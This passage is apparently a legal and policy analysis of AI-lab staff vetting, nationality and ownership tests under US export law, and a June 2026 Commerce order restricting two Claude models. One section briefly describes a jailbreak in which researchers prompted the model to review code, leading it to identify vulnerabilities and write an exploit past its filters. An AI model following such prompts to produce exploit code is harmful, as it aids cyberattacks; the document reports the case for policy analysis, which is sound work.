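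The law does not forbid employers to ask about foreign ties. Khawam and Schnabel describe the duties as applying to reports from third parties, so a lab that employs its own investigators may have more freedom to investigate. According to Constantin, Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its own staff. Private investigators, in-house or outside, still lack the government's secret information. Lyons points out that no law requires people to disclose that they belong to a foreign government's talent-recruitment programme, so a new employee could draw a second salary from a programme linked to China's military without the company knowing. A lab can ask about membership on its own form, but it may be unable to check the answer.

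The government could check some of those answers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, but the memorandum does not give anyone a right to that help. It also does not define who would qualify for vetting, what standard would apply or how a rejected employee could respond.

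Khawam and Schnabel suggest that agencies keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. They also propose that Congress override the procedural parts of California's law, and of similar state laws, for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would protect intelligence sources but would also remove an applicant's chance to notice that an investigator had confused them with someone else. People who lose a federal clearance can generally seek some form of review. A lab employee rejected on secret federal advice would need that option too, perhaps with a reviewer who can see the file.

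Progress has been slow or not public. In July, after the memorandum, Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that the White House had not yet set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI, as it had for quantum technology. The 120 days ran out in early October, and it is unclear whether any agency has begun to help a lab vet its staff.

In December, the White House published five dated commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, none of which concerns staff vetting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them as an internal safety team, an external auditor, a timetable for technical controls, minimum standards for those controls and a review by an independent board committee.

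In April, two US senators wrote to nine AI companies asking how they vet and monitor people with privileged access and how many Chinese nationals they employ, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that proposals at a Senate hearing that month included authorizing federal contractors to check their employees for foreign influence.

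Labs also vet their own staff. According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, restricts access and monitors insider risk, but outsiders cannot tell how thorough those checks are. In its filing before going public, the company said that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. Identity proofing can catch some of these applicants before vetting starts. The company also warned in the filing that foreign governments and competitors could pressure employees after they join, which a check at hiring cannot rule out.

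### Privacy and family abroad

A full clearance inquiry is far more intrusive than a passport scan. It can cover an applicant's sex life, drinking, debts and mental health. Applicants can refuse to answer, but those who refuse normally don't get the clearance, so their consent is not entirely free. SEAD-4 limits some inferences. For example, officials may not count counselling by itself against an applicant. A private lab that borrowed the questions without the limits would collect the same private information about people whose pay and promotion it also decides. Khawam and Schnabel's grading would partly address this objection by reserving the deepest inquiry for a few jobs, but the people in those jobs would still have little privacy.

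State laws add further obstacles, since employers face not only California's disclosure duties but also rules on privacy, consumer reports and automated decisions that differ between states. A lab that used software to score its staff for insider risk might have to satisfy several of these at once. Khawam and Schnabel consider such rules poorly suited to jobs with national-security implications, because legislators wrote them with ordinary jobs in mind. But workers need protection from mistaken reports, and an engineer whom an investigator wrongly links to a foreign spy agency has more to lose than most.

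The hardest objection to background checks is that the burden falls mostly on immigrants and their children, who make up much of the AI workforce. SEAD-4 forbids discrimination by national origin, but its foreign-influence guideline leaves an engineer with parents in Shanghai with a family tie to explain that a colleague with parents in Ohio doesn't have. There is a sound reason to ask about family abroad, because a government can threaten relatives within its reach.

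An average error rate can hide this burden. Suppose 500 of a lab's 2,000 employees have close relatives in a country that worries investigators, and the check wrongly flags 3% of them but a third of 1% of everyone else. It would wrongly flag 15 people from the smaller group and 5 from the larger. The overall error rate would be 1%, but three-quarters of the people wrongly flagged would come from a quarter of the staff. A lab could detect this by comparing the two groups' results, though it would have to record which employees have relatives in which countries.

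Vetting gives these employees a chance to respond to concerns about relatives abroad. Under SEAD-4, an official can accept that contact is rare, that the relatives have no connection to the foreign government, or that the applicant has strong ties to the United States. The official decides whether the response is sufficient and must resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant.

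## Citizenship, residence, location and ownership as legal tests

A nationality rule, unlike vetting, gives applicants no chance to explain their circumstances, so the outcome depends on how the rule defines nationality. In arguments about AI access, "nationality" can mean a person's citizenship, their right to live in a country, their present location, or the ownership of their employer. Each test requires different evidence, and an applicant can pass one and fail another.

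### What proves each one

A passport or a naturalisation certificate proves citizenship. AI companies had little reason to ask for such proof until June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two Claude models. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic then changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality.

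Residence under US export law is a legal status. The law treats lawful permanent residents (green card holders) like citizens, but not people on temporary visas. An engineer who has lived legally in California for eight years on work visas is still a foreign person under the EAR.

Providers usually judge location from a request's IP address, the country of the user's phone number and the billing address. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a list of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China. Honest users can provide evidence of their location with almost no effort, but this evidence is easy to fake, and resellers sell access obtained by faking it. A person's location also changes when they travel, while their citizenship and employer stay the same.

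Company registers and corporate filings can show who owns a company and where its parent is headquartered. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that exporters use specialised software to search such records for hidden links to restricted companies. It rates the method's effectiveness as medium. The method can screen customers before a sale but cannot monitor them afterwards.

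### Ownership and headquarters rules

A list of supported countries leaves a gap, because a Chinese company can open a subsidiary in Singapore and buy access there. Anthropic tried to close this gap in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025). Its terms now exclude any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported region such as China, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies controlled from China to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services.

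The word "control" matters as much as the percentage. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60% of a start-up in Singapore. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Chinese company only 36% of the start-up, but it controls the start-up through the Dutch company. A rule that counted only the multiplied share would miss that control.

The US government also uses ownership as a test, though less consistently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence to receive US goods, and in 2025 it extended those controls to the listed companies' affiliates. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put that extension on hold in November 2025. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, and it is unclear whether BIS has renewed it.

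For advanced chips, the test is where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters in guidance that they still needed a licence to supply a company if either headquarters was in Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Under an earlier rule that combines ownership with location, the bureau requires some applicants for chip licences to list every remote user who is in China, Russia or one of six other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them.

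The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of November on rented computing power, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies the same headquarters test to a data centre's customers if the exporter of the chips knows about them. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for significant computing power at 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it. Operators cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among linked data centres, because the rule counts those centres together.

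A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence. Data centres already serving one have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these systems a smaller threat to national security.

These rules do not depend on anyone's citizenship. A data centre can rent chips to a Swiss bank that employs Chinese engineers, but it may need a licence to rent them to a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary, even if all the engineers there are Swiss.

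### Foreign nationals and foreign persons

In everyday English, a foreign national is anyone who is not a citizen of the country in question. The EAR's definition of a "foreign person" is narrower for individuals, because it leaves out permanent residents and others whom US immigration law protects, such as refugees. A Chinese citizen who has held a green card for 20 years is therefore a foreign national in the everyday sense but not a foreign person under the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that the deemed-export rules do not apply to permanent residents.

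The legal term "foreign person" is wider than "foreign national" because it also covers organisations. According to the University of Pittsburgh's compliance guide *Deemed Exports*, it includes foreign governments, international organisations and any company not incorporated or organised to do business in the United States.

Specialists blur the distinction too. Boston College's *Key Definitions* notes that people often use the two terms as synonyms. When Anthropic announced the June order, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) described it as covering any non-US national, which would include green-card holders. Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter four days later. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that the order used the definition in the EAR. If so, a provider that shut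 out everyone without a US passport would have gone further than the order required.

### The deemed-export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export to include the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A chip designer in Texas who shows controlled drawings to an Indian engineer on a work visa therefore needs a licence if sending the drawings to India would require one.

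A similar rule applies abroad. If a laboratory in London releases the same drawings to the Indian engineer, BIS generally treats the release as a "deemed reexport" to India.

When someone has ties to several foreign countries, BIS normally counts only their most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residence. A Russian who becomes a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, and vice versa. A passport alone may not show which status came last, because its issue date does not show when the holder became a citizen.

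US rules on arms exports are stricter. They count every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College. The University of Pittsburgh says the State Department, which runs the arms rules, also considers the country of birth. The Russian who became Canadian would therefore count as Canadian for a civilian computer design, but as both Russian and Canadian for a missile part.

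The choice of country matters only if the licence requirement differs between countries. The June order covered foreign persons of every nationality, so it applied equally to a Canadian and a Russian.

### Where the tests disagree

The table applies four rules to the same applicants. The citizenship rule is hypothetical and admits only US citizens.

| Applicant | US citizens only | Foreign person under the EAR? | Anthropic's country list | Anthropic's ownership rule |
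|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in California with a green card | Excluded | No | Admitted | Not relevant |
| Russian in Toronto who became Canadian | Excluded | Yes, treated as Canadian | Admitted | Not relevant |
| US citizen in Shanghai | Admitted | No | Excluded | Not relevant |
| Singapore company with a Chinese parent | Not relevant | Yes | Admitted | Excluded |
| Delaware company with a Chinese parent | Not relevant | No | Admitted | Excluded |

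Loose wording can hurt green-card holders most, because a rule that limits access to citizens excludes them, while a rule that bars foreign persons does not. A dual national with U.S. citizenship is also not a foreign person, whatever other passport they hold.

The US citizen in Shanghai cannot use Claude under Anthropic's terms, though a nationality rule would allow it. Under export law, sending a controlled item out of the United States counts as an export regardless of who receives it, so Americans abroad have no general exemption. The June letter, as Harvard Law Review describes it, covered both sending the models out of the country and releasing them to foreign nationals. Whether it applied to this user depends on whether answering a prompt from Shanghai counts as sending the model to China.

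The two companies with Chinese parents show the largest gap in a rule about foreign persons. The Delaware company is a US company because it was incorporated in the US, even if a group in Beijing owns every share. An order limited to foreign persons would leave the company with access, although its Chinese staff on work visas would lose theirs. An ownership rule excludes the company, but only if someone discovers the parent.

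The November chip rule also tests both location and ownership. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil because it sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A locally owned company in Singapore may therefore need a licence when an American-owned company there does not.

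### The argument that access is an export

All these tests determine who counts as foreign. The June order also raised the question of whether a foreigner who chats with a model on an American server receives an export at all. The argument for treating this as an export is that the model is controlled technology, access releases that technology to the user, and releasing it to a foreign person is an export for which Commerce can require a licence.

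The claim that a release to a foreign person is an export is the most certain of the three, at least for people inside the United States, because the EAR explicitly defines such a release as an export. According to the Harvard Law Review, Congress also appears to have accepted BIS's authority to regulate deemed exports. The other two claims are much less certain.

### Whether the model is controlled technology

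US export rules normally control an item by giving it an entry on a list. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added an entry for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and according to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule formally removed the entry.

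In June, Commerce instead used an "is informed" letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS can send a company such a letter to impose a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The absence of a list entry therefore does not defeat the government's case.

This letter has a weaker legal basis. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce cited a provision on military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but then restricted foreigners from all countries. Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law seems to fit a new AI model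 better, but it does not settle whether using a model is the same as receiving it.

Anthropic could also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available, which Harvard Law Review considers plausible. The public could use Fable 5, but only Anthropic and its partners had the weights. To claim the exception, Anthropic would have to argue that giving people access to the model counts as distributing it. That would conflict with its best argument against the order, which is that access is not distribution.

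Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest target for export controls because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so such a control would mainly affect Anthropic employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, including some of the researchers who might fix the flaws that worry the government.

### Whether access releases the model

BIS's own opinions on cloud computing are the best evidence against the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that the EAR did not cover renting out computing power over the internet, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

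The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) came closer to the case of a hosted model, because it dealt with foreign users who ran a program on a US server without downloading it. BIS decided that this was not an export of software, even if the user was a foreign government and the program contained encryption that would have needed a licence to be sent abroad. Prompting Claude is much the same, since the user's text goes to the server and the result comes back.

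In the same opinion, BIS also wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context", a reservation that helps the government. A model that explains how to build something might convey controlled technology, while a program that returns a sorted spreadsheet probably does not.

Later rules mostly support the older view. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology, so briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. A Claude user sees neither the weights nor the source code. Even the 2025 rule that controlled weights treated access separately. Its conditions for approved data centres did not prohibit them from offering API access to AI models, according to the regulation text on CustomsMobile. BIS reserved the option to ban such access, but only if it put equivalent restrictions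 on computers in the United States.

The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the November rule materially narrows the old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. Commerce wrote the rule five months after the order to Anthropic and could have used it to define access to a model as an export, but regulated the supply of chips instead.

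In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. The inference is reasonable but not strong, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

BIS has always claimed some authority over cloud services. In its 2009 opinion, BIS warned that a provider may need a licence if the provider knows that its service will directly help someone develop missiles or chemical or biological weapons. The missile restriction depended on where the activity took place or which country carried it out, and BIS noted that being a citizen of that country was not enough to trigger it. This power suits cases in which a provider learns what a particular customer is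 doing, but it cannot easily justify excluding every foreigner in advance.

An older rule also restricted the use of computers by nationality. Companies that exported certain computers under a licence exception had to keep citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely. BIS decided in 2009 that the restriction was impractical when a cloud service spread work over many machines and nobody could tell which one a user had reached. The precedent shows that BIS can attach a nationality rule to remote access, but this rule was a condition on computers that had already been exported.

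### Object code and distillation

Under the EAR, giving source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which machines run. A skilled engineer can recover something like the source code from the object code, though the work is slow and the result imperfect.

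The Commerce Department might answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release. Anthropic's own warnings about Chinese labs support that argument. Harvard Law Review counters that if providing object code is not a controlled release just because the code could be reverse engineered, providing access to a model should not be one just because the model could be distilled.

The comparison with object code is strongest for foreigners inside the United States, because the exclusion of object code applies only to deemed exports. Sending object code abroad is still an export of software, so for a user in Paris the opinions on cloud computing are more useful than this comparison.

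Distillation also happens in practice, and a court might accept that a campaign as large as the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba takes something of value out of the country. Even then, the distiller gets a new model with different weights, not a copy of Claude. A Canadian lawyer who asks Claude a hundred questions gets neither a copy nor a new model. Distillation is therefore a much better argument for limiting bulk extraction than for banning foreigners.

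Weights are hard to classify in this scheme. The entry that BIS removed in November classed them as technology, and according to Harvard Law Review, a foreign employee's access to them is probably a release. But weights are like object code in that machines run them and people cannot read them. If a court treated them as object code, giving them to a foreign employee in California would not be a deemed export, though sending them to another country would still be an export.

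BIS concluded in a 2011 opinion that a cloud provider made no deemed export when its foreign administrators could see customers' controlled technology, because the provider was not the exporter. Export Law Blog objected that anyone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, whether or not they are an exporter in the usual sense. The objection fits the wording of the rule better than BIS's reasoning does, and an AI lab would be unwise to rely on the BIS opinion when foreign engineers can access its weights.

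### Whether the answers are controlled

Under a different theory, it doesn't matter whether users receive the model. Rozenshtein argues that some of a model's answers could themselves count as technology, which the EAR defines as information necessary for, among other things, the development or use of controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Claude gave a foreign user the missing part of a controlled cyberweapon, the user would clearly have received that part.

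This is the government's most promising argument, and it fits the reservation in BIS's 2014 opinion. But it applies only to particular answers, and the June order covered two whole models. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not mention outputs or identify any controlled items that those outputs might help develop. Access to answers the model has not yet written is also only potential, and BIS does not regard potential access as a release.

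Rozenshtein sees one way Commerce could use the risk of dangerous answers to justify a general ban. It could argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop controlled information from reaching foreigners, so only a complete block would work. The order's legality would then depend on how well the filters performed, which the two sides disputed. Under this argument, better filters would remove the reason for the ban, and the user's nationality would matter only for the few answers that contain controlled information.

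Greenberg Traurig warned that a business might make a deemed export if foreign employees could reach a restricted model, even indirectly, through its internal tools. If individual answers counted as exports, the business would have to consider what each employee asked as well as who they were.

### Other legal powers

The Treasury Department's sanctions cover some services that the EAR does not. Those against Russia, for example, already cover certain cloud-based services. But the law behind the sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay also considers an executive order on foreign threats to American information technology, but finds it ill-suited because its drafters meant it for imports. The essay concludes that no single set of rules squarely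 supports the directive. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, likewise says it is unsettled whether export law applies to a foreigner's use of a hosted American model.

### Legion Legaltech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, the litigation technology start-up Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that Legion has offices in Canada and that its Canadian teams lost access to the models. Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it, according to The Next Web (2026).

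MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR. It also argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which would matter if the government relied on its emergency economic powers.

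Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual court review of government agencies. This may explain why Legion argued that the order fell outside the Act, and not only that Commerce had used its powers badly.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. US courts generally decide only live disputes, so the government could ask the court to dismiss the case because there is no longer an order to vacate. Legion could answer that Commerce remains free to send a similar letter. There has been no public sign of a ruling or dismissal, and whether access is an export remains unresolved.

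### Limits from discrimination law

A lab that hired only US citizens to avoid making deemed exports to its own staff would usually break the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire or dismiss citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. The Act makes an exception where a law, regulation or government contract requires the discrimination, but the EAR rarely requires it against these groups because it does not count them as foreign persons. The two laws are designed to work together. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* reproduces an older version of the export rule, which exempts permanent residents and refers to the Act to identify the other people it exempts.

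Employers have nevertheless paid penalties after treating everyone without US citizenship as a foreign person. In February 2019 the Department of Justice announced a settlement with Honda Aircraft Company, a jet maker in North Carolina. Because it misunderstood the EAR and the rules on arms exports, the company had published at least 25 job advertisements that required a particular citizenship status. It agreed to pay a civil penalty of $44,626, train its staff and accept monitoring by the department.

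These protections do not extend to engineers on temporary work visas. An employer may need an export licence before showing them controlled technology, and this part of the Act does not stop the employer from preferring a candidate who needs no licence. The Act also covers employment, not the sale of services, so a green-card holder whom an AI provider wrongly excluded as a customer would need a different legal ground for a complaint.

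## The June 2026 order against foreign access to two Claude models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign persons access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The episode lasted 18 days and was the clearest trial of a nationality rule for hosted models. According to Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular leading AI model.

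### The jailbreak and the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public with strong filters against help with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. US officials had tested Fable 5 before its release. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had also approved the launch.

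Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, or a way to prompt Fable that got past its filters. According to Anthropic, they essentially asked the model to read a specific body of code and fix any flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie writes that the finding reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

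The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Reuters' source said the administration contacted the company on Friday 12 June, the day of the order. If officials gave no earlier warning, Anthropic had only hours to respond.

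The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main instruction: "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". Anthropic needed that licence to export either model or release it to a foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations and cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of that risk. Within hours, the company had disabled both models worldwide, but its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

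### Why Americans lost access too

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said only that the full shutdown was necessary "to ensure compliance". On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that it was necessary because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

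That explanation is credible. Anthropic could have blocked requests from abroad by IP address, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Privacy Pointers' *The Fable 5 Shutdown* notes that a provider cannot tell whether a developer in Texas is a citizen or a visa holder. To keep serving foreigners, Anthropic would have needed licences covering every foreign national affected, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*.

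A narrower response would have required different records for each kind of customer. For private users, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship, permanent residence or refugee status, which its existing identity checks did not reliably provide. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* quotes Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar as saying that the company's new privacy terms on identity checks had nothing to do with either model.

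For business customers, Anthropic needed to know who was using the model through each company's account. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might send requests to Fable, then find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach those tools. A company that had built Fable into a public app would also have had to check its own users. When customers came through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, there was another layer of accounts between Anthropic and the users.

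Anthropic has not said how long this would have taken. Mythos had a small group of partners, so a few days might have been enough to collect their written assurances that only US persons would use the model. American employers already record whether new staff are citizens, permanent residents or foreigners with permission to work, but those records do not distinguish refugees, whom export law treats like citizens, from people on visas.

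Checking Fable's users would have taken much longer. If 30 million Americans had wanted it back and Anthropic's contractor could have checked a million people a day, the checks would have taken a month, longer than the order lasted. At the error rate of the best system in the General Services Administration's trial, the contractor would also have rejected about 105,000 genuine applicants a day on their first attempt. Many Americans have no passport and would have needed another proof of citizenship.

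Anthropic had little choice on the first night, but later it could have reopened Fable in stages, starting with businesses that vouched for their staff. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic had a commercial reason not to build a nationality system too, since it would have taken time and money and both sides hoped to end the dispute quickly. Some websites reported around 18 June that Fable had returned with such a system, but Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) withdrew its version of the story four days later because it could not substantiate it.

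### Whether the order fitted the danger

A jailbreak works for anyone who types the right prompt. If Anthropic had been able to tell its users apart by nationality on 12 June, it could have obeyed the order and kept serving the flawed model to every American, including any criminals. A foreign spy with an American's login would also have had access. The shutdown, which Lutnick had not ordered, stopped everyone from exploiting the flaw.

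Nationality is more relevant to the other danger, use by foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for this concern, but finds no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Anthropic already refused to sell to China, so the people who lost access were mostly in countries such as Canada, Britain and Japan.

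Officials may also have had a specific leak in mind. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but notes that the report has only one source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes American concern about Mythos partners with close ties to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic could have addressed that concern by cutting off the partner.

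The mismatch makes more sense if the administration wanted the models offline for everyone. Sacks said it had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and neither request concerned foreigners. Export law let Commerce act within hours and without public consultation, but it applies only to exports and to releases to foreign persons. On this reading, officials used a rule about foreigners because it was their quickest power. They also gave different conditions for lifting the control. Sacks said the administration would do so once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, while *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

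The disagreement about the jailbreak itself is over what should count as a danger. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government restricts a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not. Under a capability-based approach, the government restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if other available tools have the same ability. Hoefer considers the second approach stronger than its critics admit, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. But the capability-based approach could apply to nearly every leading model.

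Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added little risk beyond what other models already posed. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities that Fable had found, and that all eight models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It also said that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Sacks considered the jailbreak far more serious. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

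Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models and described the test, while the government has published no evaluation that outsiders could compare with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, Anthropic's argument about this jailbreak is stronger than the government's. A worse jailbreak is still possible, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a technique that defeats all of a model's safeguards.

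Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

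Kessler's testimony left open whether other public models had the same ability and whether Commerce had judged them by the same standard. Four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick both questions in a letter on 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). The answers matter because the administration was already feuding with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

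### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. *The Trump Administration Is Lifting Its Export Controls on Anthropic’s Mythos* (Lowell, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder whom officials liked better, replaced Amodei in the meetings. The company also stopped arguing about whether anyone could prevent every jailbreak and promised stronger safeguards.

Lutnick eased the order in a letter to Brown on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in Annex A, their foreign employees, or its own foreign staff. Semafor counted more than 100 US institutions on the list, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department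 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

This first exception based access on a person's employer instead of their nationality. A foreign engineer at a listed company could use Mythos again, but an American at an unlisted company could not, even though the original order had never barred Americans. Commerce now relied on listed companies to decide which of their staff to trust.

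On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious activity involving the models, and to work with the government on how it releases future ones. Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

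| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 listed US institutions, once Anthropic reconnected them |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | US organisations approved on 26 June, with talks under way about other partners |

The main technical fix was a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more of the harmless requests that programmers make during routine coding.

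Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It began to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak's rating would depend on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it.

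None of these published measures concerned users' nationality. Lutnick introduced Anthropic's commitments with the words "among other things", so there may be undisclosed terms. But Fable returned to users around the world, and Anthropic announced no citizenship check, so any danger that foreign users posed on 12 June would still have existed on 1 July.

### Allies, customers and rival models

Foreign governments had no part in the decision and little idea when access would return. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on choices made in Washington. Axios reported that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance at a pivotal time.

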